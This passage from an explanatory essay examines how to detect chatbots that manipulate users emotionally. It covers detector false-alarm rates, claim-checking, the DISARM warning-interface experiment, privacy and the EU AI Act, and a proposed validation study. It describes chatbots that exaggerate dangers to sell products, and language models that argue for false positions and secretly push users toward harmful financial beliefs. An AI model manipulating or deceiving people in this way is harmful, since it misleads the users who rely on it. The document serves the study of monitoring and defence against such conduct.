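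For a shop's chatbot, it may be more useful to compare its conversations with different customers. If its warnings are more frightening when the product is more expensive, but not when the danger is greater, the chatbot may be using fear to sell. This comparison requires many conversations and some knowledge of the products, and it would miss a chatbot that exaggerated every danger equally.

Checking the chatbot's claims would test what separates an honest smoke-alarm warning from a dishonest one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and language models tried to persuade others of positions that were either true or false. Language models arguing for a false position made more false and misleading statements. Of 3,563 conversations with human or language-model persuaders, only 51 contained a misleading statement without an outright false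 one. A reliable fact-checker would therefore have found a false statement in nearly all the conversations that misled people.

Language models arguing for a false position were also more likely to acknowledge the other person's view, so a considerate manner does not guarantee honesty.

Fact-checking would miss a chatbot that told the truth but steered a customer away from a product's price, and it can't verify claims about someone's marriage or state of mind. It would also flag honest mistakes. Inspecting the chatbot's instructions for a hidden aim could settle some of these cases, but usually only the operator can do this, and it wouldn't reveal an aim the chatbot learned in training.

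The last option is to use emotion only to choose conversations for closer review. Suppose the detector in the 100,000-conversation example passes its 40,280 flagged conversations to a second check, which confirms 90 per cent of the manipulative ones and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the honest ones. These error rates are invented. The second check would leave 612 correct flags and 396 false ones, so about 61 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct.

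That calculation optimistically assumes that the two stages make unrelated errors. The emotional screen and the reviewer could both mistake a bank's genuine fraud alert for manipulation. The second stage also can't recover the 320 manipulative conversations that the first one missed, which would probably include many of the calmest. A company could estimate how many it was missing by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations.

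If people carried out the second check and spent five minutes on each flagged conversation, they would need more than 3,300 hours to review them all. So either the first stage still needs a much lower false-alarm rate, or the second stage needs to be mostly automatic.

Checking claims is the best of these remedies for separating honest persuasion from manipulation, because the two differ in how accurate their claims are. Requiring a request and comparing tone mainly remove easy cases.

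### What a warning should do

The best evidence on how warnings affect people comes from Smith and colleagues, who tested their DISARM interface on 488 people in the United States. Each participant asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot secretly pushed them towards a harmful belief, for example that they should take big financial risks. Half the participants used an ordinary chat window and half used DISARM.

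After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small tag under any reply that used a manipulative tactic, labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. People could open the reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation. An earlier version kept a detailed panel on screen at all times, but the 12 people who tried it found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

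People without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a scale from 0 to 100. DISARM reduced this shift by 78 per cent, to 3.3 points. People who used it also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, against 5.0).

Many of them still went along with the conversation. About 40 per cent of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives. They more often disputed what it said or asked for something different, such as the other side of the argument.

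Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so these results show how much a correct warning can help but not what a false one does. DISARM also didn't have to detect the tactics, because the chatbot planned each one before it wrote a reply and the interface took its tags from that plan.

Smith and colleagues tried using a language model to classify tactics from the text. Its agreement with two of the researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two researchers agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49. If DISARM had used that classifier's tags, it would have labelled many replies almost at random.

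A false warning could be just as persuasive as a correct one. If DISARM had the same effect on an honest medical chatbot as on a manipulative one, it would remove most of the chatbot's influence on patients who needed to act. False warnings might also reduce trust in AI assistants in general. That trust fell in both groups once participants learned that their chatbot had been manipulative, and it might fall similarly among people who wrongly believed the same of an honest chatbot.

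Until detectors are far more precise, warnings should describe what happened without calling it manipulation. In the smoke-alarm conversation, the software could write, "This reply described a danger and then offered you a product to remove it. You could check how long your alarm lasts with the manufacturer." Both sentences are true and useful whether the old alarm lasts three years or ten. The software should call a reply manipulative only after someone has confirmed a false claim or a hidden aim.

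Shen and colleagues make a similar separation in their taxonomy, which treats identifying manipulation and judging its morality as different tasks.

The right response also depends on how much harm a delay could do. A prompt to wait a day before buying a smoke alarm does little harm if the old one works, but more if it doesn't. The same prompt could be deadly if a chatbot has just told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A monitor should therefore let urgent safety advice through and review it afterwards.

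For more serious cases, Smith and colleagues suggest stronger responses, such as helping the person switch to another chatbot or a non-AI source. They worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot", where people feel safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot because they expect the interface to warn them.

### Privacy and European law

Scoring emotion reduces customers' privacy even when the detector is right. A record of when a customer was frightened, what frightened them and how quickly they gave in would be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate them later. The shop that runs the detector may also run the chatbot, which would give it a motive to use these scores to improve its sales technique.

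False alarms add work because someone has to investigate them. In the example with 100,000 conversations, reviewers would open 39,600 in which nothing was wrong. Many of these would be about illness, grief or money, because honest people get emotional about those subjects.

Running the detector on the user's own device and deleting the scores after each conversation would reduce these risks, but the detector couldn't find patterns across customers unless someone kept at least some of the data. Scoring only the chatbot's messages would also reduce the risks, but the detector would then miss the user's reactions.

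The EU's AI Act regulates both manipulation and some kinds of emotion scoring. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A sudden change of emotion is therefore nowhere near enough to show that a chatbot has broken the law. Even a deliberate lie that sold one customer an £89 alarm might not cause significant harm.

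The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. As adopted in 2024, the Act bans these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes them as high-risk elsewhere. Organisations that use them must tell the people concerned. The rules would cover a detector that inferred fear from a caller's voice, but they seem not to cover one that analyses only typed words. Data-protection law still applies to a text-only detector if its scores relate to an identifiable person.

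These rules don't all apply yet. The ban on manipulative techniques took effect in February 2025. The transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026, and the main duties for high-risk uses of this kind will now start on 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The changes Parliament approved in June 2026 kept the law's main provisions (European Parliament, 2026, *AI Act*, press release). The law will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, October 2026, *AI Act* timeline).

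### A test that would settle the false-alarm rate

A decisive test would use conversations in which the researchers knew who was being honest. They could randomly assign each persuader, human or AI, an honest or a manipulative brief. Both groups would make the same request, such as asking someone to book a health check or donate to a charity. The honest persuaders would state their aim and use only facts that the researchers had checked. The manipulative ones would hide their aim and invent or exaggerate a danger.

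Existing experiments come close to measuring false alarms on legitimate persuasion, but they lack a suitable honest group for comparison. Akbulut and colleagues told some chatbots not to deceive people, but even those chatbots had a hidden goal.

The researchers should match honest and manipulative conversations for length and emotional intensity. People who don't know which brief each persuader had could rate the intensity. The researchers should let the persuaders choose their own emotional sequence, because a trajectory detector couldn't tell the two groups apart if both followed the same one. The test can then show whether manipulators arrange their emotions differently from honest persuaders who are just as emotional.

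A second experiment would test whether the emotional sequence affects what people do. Some chatbots would give a warning and then reassurance, others would give the same facts in a steady tone, and all would then make the same request. Half the chatbots in each group would be honest. If the change of emotion increased compliance equally for honest and dishonest chatbots, it would be a sign of influence but not of manipulation.

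The researchers should record belief shift, how well people understood the facts, and what they did, such as whether they gave away part of a bonus. After revealing everything, they could ask whether people would make the same choice again. A follow-up a week later, like the one in the study of texting while driving, would show whether people had second thoughts. The stakes would have to stay small for ethical reasons, so the results might not apply to high-stakes decisions, such as what to do with life savings.

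The researchers should lock the detector's settings before the test so that they can't adjust them to suit the results. They should also run simpler detectors on the same conversations, including one that counts turns, one that measures total emotion and one that checks claims. The trajectory detector would be worth having if it caught more manipulation than these at the same false-alarm rate, or if combining it with the claim-checker worked better than using the claim-checker alone.

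The test would have to be large. If a detector flagged none of 430 honest conversations, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate was below 0.7 per cent. At that rate, half its flags would be right if 1 per cent of conversations were manipulative. To show that the rate was below 0.07 per cent, they would need about 4,300 honest conversations with no false alarms. They would need that many for each kind of persuasion they wanted to assess, because a detector could have a low average false-alarm rate across sales, charity and medicine and still flag nearly every honest conversation with a cancer doctor.

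Estimating the base rate of manipulation would require a separate audit of randomly chosen real conversations. The auditors would need the chatbot's instructions and the facts about what it was selling. If one conversation in 1,000 were manipulative, they would have to examine 10,000 to find about ten.
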